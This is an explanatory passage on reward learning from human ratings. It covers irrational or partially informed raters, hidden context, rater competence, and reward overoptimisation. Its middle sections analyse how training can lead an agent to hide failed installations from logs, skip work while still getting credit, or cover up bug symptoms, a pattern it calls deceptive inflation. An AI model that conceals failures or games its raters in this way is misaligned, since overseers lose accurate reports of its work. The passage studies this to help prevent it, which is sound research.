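Skalse and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, which real people are unlikely to match perfectly. The rest of this section still assumes that raters see everything, but covers what happens when the other assumptions fail. The next section covers raters who don't see everything.

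### When the rater's biases are unknown

The client in the first section may have chosen the slender footbridge for its looks, or because she wrongly believed it was the stronger of the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person as a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

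Their simplest construction is a planner that ignores the reward function R and always produces the behaviour the observer saw. This planner fits every possible reward function, so the observer can't rule any out from the behaviour. Another construction reverses both the reward and the planner, since someone who skilfully pursues R behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of R and is perfectly bad at getting it. The client's choice could therefore also mean that the client wants a bridge that collapses and has misjudged which one will.

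Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A system that acts on its best guess about R might still lose at least half of the most it could lose.

One might hope to dismiss such readings as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours them, if anything. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the planner that ignores R contains little else, so it is close to the minimum. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Reversing both signs adds only a few characters to it. (The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language,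 and one could design a language that favours the sensible explanation.)

Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about behaviour in general, which includes choosing between two trajectories. They conclude that learning what someone wants requires assumptions about how that person goes wrong, and that these assumptions cannot come from watching the person. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on who is being irrational. The comparison formula includes the assumption that raters choose the better trajectory more often than not. This is often reasonable, but no number of ratings can confirm it. A developer needs other evidence, such as the result of running the program that the raters approved, and has to trust that evidence more than the ratings.

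### When the model of the rater is slightly wrong

Developers have some idea of how people err, but it is never exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in the assumed model of a person can distort the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations, in which people perform a task and a program infers the reward from what they do.

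Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, and for any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum possible. This person deviates from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely to happen outside a proof.

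Their positive result requires the person's behaviour to respond to the reward in a regular way. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Formally, the logarithm of the probability of each action must be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters θ. The expected error in θ then has a limit:

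$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred and the true reward parameters. On the right, D measures how far, on average, the person's actual choices diverge from the assumed model in the situations the person gets into. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared distance.

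The researchers tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed they were near-perfect pilots would put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers changed the program's model of the player step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards the actual players, the error in the pad's location shrank, with no sudden failures.

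This is encouraging for biases that developers can study and model, but much less so for flaws that raters cannot see. The constant c in the formula increases with how sharply choices respond to the reward. If a rater cannot see a flaw, her choices stay the same however much the flaw matters, so c is zero for that part of the reward and the formula provides no guarantee about it.

Knowing what kind of error people make can matter more than how irrational they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always used the standard noise formula, and found that the wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they do not see a larger one further off. Inference that accounts for this gains little information about the distant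 reward from the choice, while inference that treats the person as noisy but far-sighted concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable.

### Raters who know different things

The cases so far involved one rater, or many interchangeable ones. Usually a reward model learns from a mixed group, without data on which rater made which comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but does not reach the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who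 need the money.

A rater's knowledge can be hidden context too. Suppose 80% of raters cannot see a dangerous error in a medical answer and rate it 1 point above a safer answer because it reads better. The other 20% are pharmacists, who would rate it 10 points below. Averaged over all raters, the safer answer scores 1.2 points higher. But a comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, not how strongly or why. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore scores the dangerous answer about 1.4 higher (ln 4, from the 80:20 split).

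Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of these averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also state that ordinary training gets the order right if the part of the judgement that varies with hidden context is harmless noise, meaning that it is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for all of them, and some technical conditions hold. The pharmacists break this condition because knowledge changes the verdict on some answers and not on others.

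The reward model instead learns to rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the other answers. This ranking can be wrong even when most raters are right. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. Three raters in five see this and rank them A, B, C. The other two don't see why A is good and rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

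| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to either alternative, but the reward model scores B highest because everyone prefers B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the ranking of two good answers can depend on which bad answers the raters saw. The three well-informed raters could also put A first by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

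Their remedy is to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters compared half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, with no label showing which instruction applied. When they trained on each half alone, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other. With both halves together this fell to 53%, which showed that the scores also depended on information missing from the data.

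An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving. Ranking replies by the low end of their predicted range cut this to 13.4% with the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The reward models date from 2023, so the exact rates are of historical interest. The same method would work for the pharmacists, because their disagreement would widen the range for the dangerous answer. But if no rater notices the problem, the range stays narrow and the answer looks safe.

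### One verdict on many steps

Trajectories raise a further difficulty, because a rater gives one verdict on a long series of actions. The usual formula assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. As the first section mentioned, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that they seem to judge how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible, which the paper calls regret. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

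$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left(G + V(\text{end})\right)$$

where G is the clip's total reward and V is the best total obtainable from a given position onwards.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses a point for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual summed-reward formula predicts that raters will be evenly split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips with equal totals, and points out that many projects use the summed-reward formula to interpret real human preferences.

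A novice who judges by regret relies on her own estimate of V, so errors in that estimate enter her ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training raters and rewording the question could move them towards whichever preference model the learning algorithm assumed. The choice of preference model may matter less for language models, since the paper notes that the main method of fine-tuning them can be derived from either one.

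A single rating for a whole session also doesn't show which steps caused it. For example, a coding agent might run 200 commands and get a low rating because one of them deleted the wrong file. The reward model can isolate that command only by comparing the session with others that share most of the other commands. If the deletion and some harmless command always occur together, their effects on the rating can't be separated.

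Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole trajectories leave some ambiguity in how a return is divided among the steps, because the reward for one step can rise if the reward for later steps falls to compensate. For example, ten points for finishing a task is equivalent to five points for reaching the halfway mark and five for finishing, provided that nobody can finish without passing the halfway mark (and ignoring any discount for delay). Such changes never alter which policy is best. Under ideal conditions, comparisons of short fragments would remove this ambiguity too, but they also force raters to guess what happens next.

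*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason. Its method uses the comparisons to correct a reward function written by a person. When a rater disagrees with the written reward, it could mean either that the preferred trajectory deserves more reward or that the rejected one deserves less. The method lowers the reward of the rejected trajectory by default, because most known failures of handwritten rewards come from rewarding something too generously. This default assumes that whoever wrote the reward made the same kind of error, and the method still relies on the rater to reject the worse trajectory.

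### Estimating each rater's competence

A developer could give more weight to ratings from more accurate raters. If raters' errors are independent, the ideal weight for a rater who is right with probability a is ln(a/(1−a)). One rater who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time (a weight of 2.20 against a combined 2.03).

The developer has to estimate the raters' accuracy without knowing the right answers, and in some cases can do so from how often the raters agree. Suppose three raters choose between two answers and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The first and third agree in 58%, and the second and third in 56%. The developer can work backwards from these three rates to the three accuracies, but accuracies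 of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same rates. The rates alone therefore can't show whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal again, and the usual solution is to assume that raters do better than chance on the whole.

In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) builds an estimate of rater competence into a learning algorithm called warmPref-PS. The algorithm starts with stored comparisons from raters of varying competence, then continues to learn by trial and error. In a simplified setting where rewards are a linear function of known features, it gives up significantly less reward while learning. Agnihotri also tests how sensitive the algorithm is to wrong or unknown competence levels. Such methods often represent competence as a separate parameter, β, for each rater. Because β is normally positive,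 they can account for a rater whose choices are uninformative but not for one who tends to prefer the worse answer.

A single competence figure also ignores differences between subjects, since someone who judges Python code well may know nothing about tax law. Shared mistakes are more damaging. If two raters miss the same flaw and an expert catches it, the two agree with each other, so the method rates the expert as unreliable and gives less weight to the only correct rating. Mixing in test items with known answers would restore the expert's weight, but someone has to know those answers, and the items have to contain the kind of flaw the other raters miss.

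Raters may share mistakes because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material or other sustained strain could change what raters reward. They separate two effects. If strain pushes judgements in one direction for a long period, averaging does not remove the shift, even when raters err independently of one another. If errors are also correlated between raters, each additional rating adds less information. By the standard formula, n ratings with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 ratings are equivalent to about four independent ones, and no number of ratings is equivalent to more than five.

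Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and report no measurements of the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and there is less about people who compare answers. The hypothesis would also be hard to test on existing data. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the shift, because raters under the same strain would agree. Researchers would have to compare ratings made under different conditions, but the datasets available to them usually don't record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier, and don't always identify the rater.

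## What does training reward when the rater sees only part of what happened?

Raters can all make the same mistake because none of them saw the part of the trajectory that mattered. In 2023, for example, people could give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs up or down without seeing the online content that its plugins had retrieved. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training rewards in such cases. The paper is theoretical, with small simulations and no human raters, so it can show what training favours under stated assumptions but not how often those assumptions hold.

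### What training infers from a partial view

Suppose an agent installs software and the rater sees only its log file. In the theory, the trajectory s is the sequence of states, with true return G(s), and the observation o is what the rater saw of it. Different trajectories can produce the same log, so the rater has to guess which one occurred. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to trajectory s after seeing o. These probabilities must sum to one, but they do not have to be well founded.

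The rater judges each log by the return she expects, averaged over the trajectories that she thinks may lie behind it, and her choices between logs follow the usual comparison formula. Ordinary RLHF has no term for her belief. It treats her choices as if she had seen the trajectories themselves. With unlimited comparisons, it infers this return for each trajectory, apart from a constant added to all of them:

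$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here O(s) is the observation that trajectory s produces, and the sum runs over every trajectory s′ that might have happened. Two trajectories that produce the same observation get the same inferred return, even if one succeeds and the other fails disastrously.

Averaging G over a policy's trajectories gives the policy's true value, J. Averaging G_obs gives its apparent value, J_obs, and this is what training maximises. (The derivation assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation. If what the rater sees varies by chance, the formula no longer follows exactly.)

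### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, the agent first installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can use the ordinary command, which logs both successes and failures, or one that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. The rater may dislike a hidden failure more than a visible one because she cannot promptly fix a problem she doesn't know about, so a hidden failure loses 5 + r points, where r is the extra penalty.

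A log that ends after the drivers can now mean that the agent stopped there, or that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability p, she scores this short log at −p(5 + r), taking an honest stop as zero. She scores a visible failure at −5. Training therefore favours hiding failures when

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With r = 1 and p = 0.5, the rater scores the hidden failure at −3, but its true value is −6. Reporting the failure would have scored −5, so hiding it raises the score by 2 points but lowers the true value by 1. Training favours hiding the failure unless she is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a short log conceals one.

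The table compares the agent's three options when the installation has a 50% chance of success. It includes the point for the drivers.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA with ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors discarded | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Lang and colleagues checked this case by training a reward model on all 28 pairs of trajectories, using a simulated rater's choice probabilities. The best policy under the learned reward discarded error messages in all ten training runs.

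### How suspicion penalises an honest stop

A more suspicious rater would solve the problem in this case. Once p exceeds 5/6, hiding looks worse to the rater than reporting, and training selects ordinary logging, which is actually the best option.

But suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. The agent should then stop after the drivers, because the installation is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above one in three. Here are the same three options for a rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure.

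| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with ordinary logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors discarded | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Training now favours making an attempt even when it has a 90% chance of failing, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than silence that looks like a cover-up.

A more trusting rater would not help either. A rater who never suspects anything correctly gives stopping 1 point, but she gives an attempt with errors discarded 2 points on average, because she gives full credit when it succeeds and takes it for an honest stop when it fails. If q is the chance of success, the hidden attempt scores higher than stopping by q(10 + p(5 + r)), which is positive for every p. Suspicion lowers the score of the short log, which an agent that stops always leaves and an agent that hides its failures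 leaves only when it fails. So when an attempt has some chance of success but is not worth making, no amount of trust or suspicion makes training favour the honest stop.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two bad outcomes differ in kind, and Lang and colleagues define each of them in terms of how far the rater misjudges a trajectory. The overestimation error is the amount by which a trajectory looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

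$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Averaging these errors over a policy's trajectories gives the policy's errors, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. The definitions then compare the policy with a reference policy, which is truly optimal in this theory.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the rater. A policy that discards error messages is an example. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half of the attempts fail, so the average overestimation is 1.5, compared with zero under ordinary logging.

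A policy shows *overjustification* when its underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. The suspicious rater underestimates the honest stop by 5.4 points. The hopeless but visible attempt removes this error but lowers true value by 3.5 points. The name alludes to a psychological effect in which people who receive external rewards come to depend on them for motivation.

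According to the paper's central theorem, a policy that is optimal for the inferred return but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse to the rater.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any trajectory, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so subtracting them gives the gap between the inferred and the true return. Averaged over a policy's trajectories, this becomes

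$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the optimal policy and a lower true value, so the gap between apparent and true value is larger for the trained policy. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

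The theorem follows mostly from its definitions. It assumes that training has ended with an inferior policy and classifies the ways this can happen. It doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome or estimate the damage. The definitions also leave out motives. A policy can show deceptive inflation without any representation of the rater, as with the robot gripper in the first section, and it can count as overjustifying even if its worse performance has nothing to do with revealing information.

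Overestimation alone is a poor sign of harm. In some of the paper's further examples, raters overestimate a policy that is in fact optimal. In another, raters can't tell the best action from a disastrous one, so training leads to a suboptimal action that raters underestimate.

A policy can also mislead raters about events it did not cause. For example, an agent may take over a system whose starting condition the rater can't see. Training can favour skipping a useful extra step if it would reveal that the system started in terrible condition, or taking a harmful step if it would reveal that the system started in very good condition.

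### Credit for work that leaves no trace

An agent needs a special command to hide an error, but it can also benefit from ambiguity by doing nothing. In the paper's second example, the agent installs the programming language Python for 1 point and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points and a visible failure subtracts 1. The standard command logs only errors, so the log looks the same whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or stopped after Python. A "verbose" command also logs successes, but the rater finds the extra output annoying and deducts a point when the installation succeeds.

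With a 50% chance of success, the standard command is worth 3 points, the verbose one 2.5, and stopping without trying either 1. But if the rater is 90% confident that silence means NumPy is installed, stopping appears to be worth 5.5 points, more than either command, because an agent that never tries never visibly fails. Training therefore produces an agent that skips the installation and still gets credit for it.

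If she is only 10% confident, stopping looks worth 1.5 points to her and the verbose command looks worth 2.5, so training selects the verbose command. The agent then does the work but produces far too much output to prove it. Training selects the verbose command when her confidence is below 30% and stopping when it is above. It never selects the standard command, because a success under that command looks the same as stopping and a failure looks worse, so on average it looks worse than stopping whatever she believes.

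### Answering strategically and knowing the policy

A rater who understands the problem might try to compensate by changing her answers. Lang and colleagues use an abstract example with three actions to show that this is sometimes impossible. Suppose an agent finds a bug and can leave it alone, cover up the symptom or repair the cause. The rater wants the repair but cannot tell it from the cover-up, and the repair occasionally fails and leaves the bug visible. No set of answers will then make training favour the repair. If her answers favour trajectories in which the bug seems to be gone, training produces an agent that covers up the symptom, because the cover-up never visibly fails. If they favour trajectories with a visible bug, it produces an agent that leaves the bug alone.

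Knowing more about the policy would help the rater. If she knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about its environment, the policy's apparent value equals its true value. She may still misjudge individual trajectories, but her errors cancel on average. She could rate the policy correctly without watching it. The paper calls this case unrealistic and does not build on it.

In the installation example, a rater who thinks a short log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure would be right if half of all short logs did. Training then produces an agent that always attempts the installation and hides every failure, so every short log now conceals one and her estimate, reasonable for the earlier behaviour, is too low. If she found out, her suspicion would rise and further training could restore ordinary logging. But she would have to learn about the failures from something other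 than the log, and her new suspicion would lead her to penalise the agent for honestly stopping when the installation is not worth attempting.

### Recovering the true return from a known belief

An engineer who knew what the rater saw and believed could try to correct for her partial view. This is straightforward when her view is merely noisy. Suppose two outcomes, worth −1 and 2, are equally likely, and the rater perceives the correct one two times in three. When she perceives the bad outcome, she expects a value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0. When she perceives the good one, she expects ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × (−1) = 1. An engineer who knows the two-thirds figure can solve these two equations for the outcomes' values and recover −1 and 2.

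Hidden events are harder to correct for because several trajectories look the same to the rater, which leaves fewer equations than unknowns. The structure of the task can sometimes supply the missing information, because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, and those states may also occur in trajectories that the rater can tell apart.

This happens in the NumPy example. An empty log scores 0 and a log that shows only a failed attempt at NumPy scores −1, so a visible failure lowers the score by 1. A log that shows Python followed by a failed attempt scores 0, so installing Python and stopping must be worth 1. The optimistic rater gives the ambiguous log 5.5 and is 90% confident that it means success. If x is the return of a silent success, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x = 5.5, which gives the correct value of 6. In the paper's simulations, an AI whose training took the rater's belief into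 account chose the standard command for both the optimistic and the pessimistic rater.

The same correction fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent discards errors, and the true reward is 10 points in both cases. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees the message, her ratings show only that their rewards average 10. Rewards of 0 for success with ordinary logging and 20 for success with errors discarded would fit her ratings as well as the true rewards do, and a policy trained on them would discard its errors.

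Lang and colleagues give a general condition for when the correction works. B is a table of the rater's probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by G, the list of true returns, gives BG, the return she expects for each observation. At most, BG can be learned from her comparisons. Adding a change G′ to the returns does not affect the ratings if BG′ = 0, meaning that for each observation the changes average to zero under her belief. The set of all such changes is called the kernel of B.

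Many of these changes are impossible, because returns have to be sums of rewards for states. Let Γ be the operation that adds up these rewards along each trajectory. Its image, im Γ, contains every set of returns that some reward function could produce. Apart from the usual constant, the ratings leave open only the changes that belong to both sets:

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The paper calls this overlap the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine every return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. That is the case for NumPy, but for CUDA the overlap includes the change that moves 10 points from one kind of success to the other.

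Timing sometimes removes an ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, two states look identical to the rater but tend to last different lengths of time. A short gap in the record is more likely to mean one state than the other, while a longer gap is equally likely to mean either. The two kinds of gap give two different equations, which are enough to work out what each state is worth.

Where ambiguity remains, taking the rater's belief into account does not guarantee an improvement. In the CUDA simulation with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, the AI system still learned to hide failures under the corrected training. With a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, it correctly learned to stop. Both cases were ambiguous, so the result depended on which of the compatible rewards training happened to produce.

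The correction can even do harm. Suppose two actions look the same to the rater and are both worth 0, while a third looks different and is worth 1. Ordinary training correctly favours the third. Corrected training could assign the first two values of 5 and −5, which also average to 0 for a rater who thinks both equally likely. The system would then choose the action valued at 5, which is actually worth 0. Lang and colleagues leave open how a system should choose among rewards compatible with the ratings, or act cautiously when it can't.

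### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

So far the engineer has known B exactly, which nobody does. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause limited errors in the result. Suppose the assumed belief differs from the real one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough. The inferred return G̃ then satisfies

$$\lVert \tilde{G} - G \rVert \le \rho \, \lVert G \rVert \, Q$$

where Q is a number that depends on the rater's real belief. Halving the possible error in B halves the limit on the error in the returns. The same limit applies to the error in the value of any policy.

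This is reassuring only if Q is small, and the NumPy example shows when it is not. The optimistic rater is 90% confident that silence means success. If the engineer assumes 85%, the calculation values a silent success at 6.3 points instead of 6. The pessimistic rater is 10% confident and scores the ambiguous log at 1.5. If the engineer assumes 5% for her, the same calculation gives 11 points. An error of five percentage points distorts the result far more in the second case because the value of a silent success barely affects the rating from which the engineer has to infer it. If a rater gives an outcome zero probability, her ratings contain no information about its value. Hong and colleagues' guarantee in the previous section failed for the same reason.

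A rater judging work beyond their expertise is likely to give little or no probability to the flaws an expert would look for, so the correction is weakest for the work where the developer most needs it.

The engineer also has to find out what the rater believes, which Lang and colleagues call an open question. The ratings cannot settle it. In the CUDA example, the rater scores a short log 3 points below an honest stop if she suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5 and r is 1, and also if the probability is 0.6 and r is 0. She minds concealment only in the first case, but she makes the same choices in both. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so the engineer needs another source of information, such as asking raters what they think happened when a log is short. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is a later paper about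 modelling what people believe an AI system has done.

### Which kinds of missing expertise fit the model

The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification applies more widely than the rest of the theory. Its proof uses the gap between the inferred and the true return, and holds whatever causes that gap. The theorem would therefore also cover a rater who reads every line of a program but misunderstands it, as long as her choices follow the comparison formula for some score. Correcting for her mistakes is much harder, because the engineer has to write down her ignorance as a belief about hidden facts.

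Lack of time fits this description well. A rater who reads only the first 20 of 200 commands is in the same position as one whose log stops there. If she picks commands to read at random, her observations vary by chance, and the formula for the inferred return holds only roughly. Delayed consequences also fit, if the trajectory includes the months after the rating and the rater has a belief about what will happen then. Even the effect of confident wording can be described this way. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who found the fewest errors in assertive texts, rated as if they believed that a confident author is usually right.

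The theory fits less well when the rater sees everything but fails to understand it. A reviewer might read a whole program without realising that two of its processes can overwrite each other's data. One can still treat the bug as a hidden fact to which she gives a probability of, say, 5%, since the theory allows beliefs that don't follow from the evidence. In the CUDA example, though, a single number described the rater's suspicion of every short log. Here the engineer would need a separate number for every program, depending on how suspicious its code looks to a novice, and would also need to know which programs contain the bug. Anyone who knew all that could rate the programs directly.

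A reviewer who has never heard of such bugs has no estimate of how likely they are. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments people form beliefs only about some features of what happened, not about whole trajectories. They also say it is unrealistic to assume, as they do, that raters compute an expected return. A rater may know that a change to a program carries a small risk of losing data but have no sensible way to weigh that risk against the gain in speed. Her rating could then be wrong even if her facts and probabilities were all right, and a better model of her beliefs would not correct it.

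The model also assumes a single rater with fixed goals. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers differed in their goals (G), not their beliefs (B). In the pharmacist example, the goals were the same but the beliefs differed, so the model would need a separate B for each group and a record of who gave which rating.

Lang and colleagues also simplify by assuming that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They deliberately leave out systems that report on their own work, such as one that manages a person's savings and tells her they are growing when they are not. In the installation example, they get round this restriction by treating a hidden failure and a visible one as different states. A false report could perhaps be handled in the same way.

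*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) explicitly models how an AI assistant's actions affect what a person observes. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant both act, and the assistant is supposed to serve the person's goals. In the games studied here, either may see only part of the state. An action by the assistant counts as interference if another available action would have given the person a more informative view of the state. A gripper that blocks the camera would qualify. Unlike a rater who only compares finished trajectories, the person in these games can also act, and in some versions the two can communicate directly.

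## Why can ratings that are right on average fail once they are optimised?

Training selects for answers with high ratings, and an answer can get a high rating because it is good or because the rater erred in its favour. Training therefore selects partly for rater errors, even when those errors cancel out on average, though this is not always harmful.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to the same question, and each answer's rating is its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated answer then has an expected rating of about 3.5 and an expected quality of about 1.8. Its expected rating is twice its expected quality, but selecting by rating has still helped a great deal, because an answer picked at random has an expected quality of 0. With 10,000 answers, the best-rated answer's expected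 rating rises to 5.4 and its expected quality to 2.7.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error are independent and normal with a mean of zero, an answer with rating r has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{rating}=r] = r\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

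If the error and the quality have equal variance, half of any rise in the rating reflects higher quality, on average. If the error's variance is nine times as large, only a tenth does, but expected quality still rises with the rating. Noise of this kind makes training less effective but not harmful.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak version, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does damage. Neither version applies to the 100 answers. When one of them does apply to a learned reward, the result is called overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*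 (2023) describes the usual course, in which both improve for a while and then true quality often begins to decline.

### Errors that depend on quality

Ratings can be right on average at every level of quality and still lead to overoptimisation. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example. Quality again follows a standard normal distribution. Raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly, but their errors on middling answers (quality between −1 and 1) have a standard deviation of 2. These errors average out to zero, so answers with a quality of 0.5 get an average rating of 0.5.

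Only about one answer in a billion has a quality of 6 or more. But about one in 800 is a middling answer that an error has lifted to a rating of 6 or more, so nearly all the answers with such ratings are middling. Working through the example gives these averages:

| Answers rated at least | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Selecting by rating helps at first, since the average answer has a quality of 0, but demanding even higher ratings then makes the answers worse. (For extreme ratings the average creeps up towards 1, though it regains 0.74 only at ratings that practically never occur. The footnote gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip. Its point still holds, because with independent errors of this kind quality would keep rising without limit.)

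The previous example worked because the rating errors were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Checking that ratings are unbiased does not show that this is true. A developer would also need to know how large the errors are for different kinds of answer, especially the highest-rated ones.

### Effort moves to what raters can see

Answers have a limited length and agents have limited time, so improving one aspect of the work can make another worse. Suppose a policy spends a share a of its effort on layout, which raters can see, and the remaining share b = 1 − a on fact-checking, which they can't. Suppose also that the true value of the work is √a + √b, so each kind of effort has diminishing returns. An even split gives the best value, about 1.41. If ratings depend only on a, training shifts effort to layout until the policy does no fact-checking, and the value is then 1.

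The ratings may look reliable for quite a while. A policy that starts with a = 0.1 produces work worth 1.26, and the value climbs to 1.41 as training raises a to 0.5. Anyone who compared ratings with true value during this period would have found that they rose together. The value then falls slowly to 1.26 at a = 0.9, and more steeply to 1.00 at a = 1. Raters judge layout correctly throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general case, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and the reward includes only some of them. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. This is because, if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further to gain more of an attribute that the reward includes.

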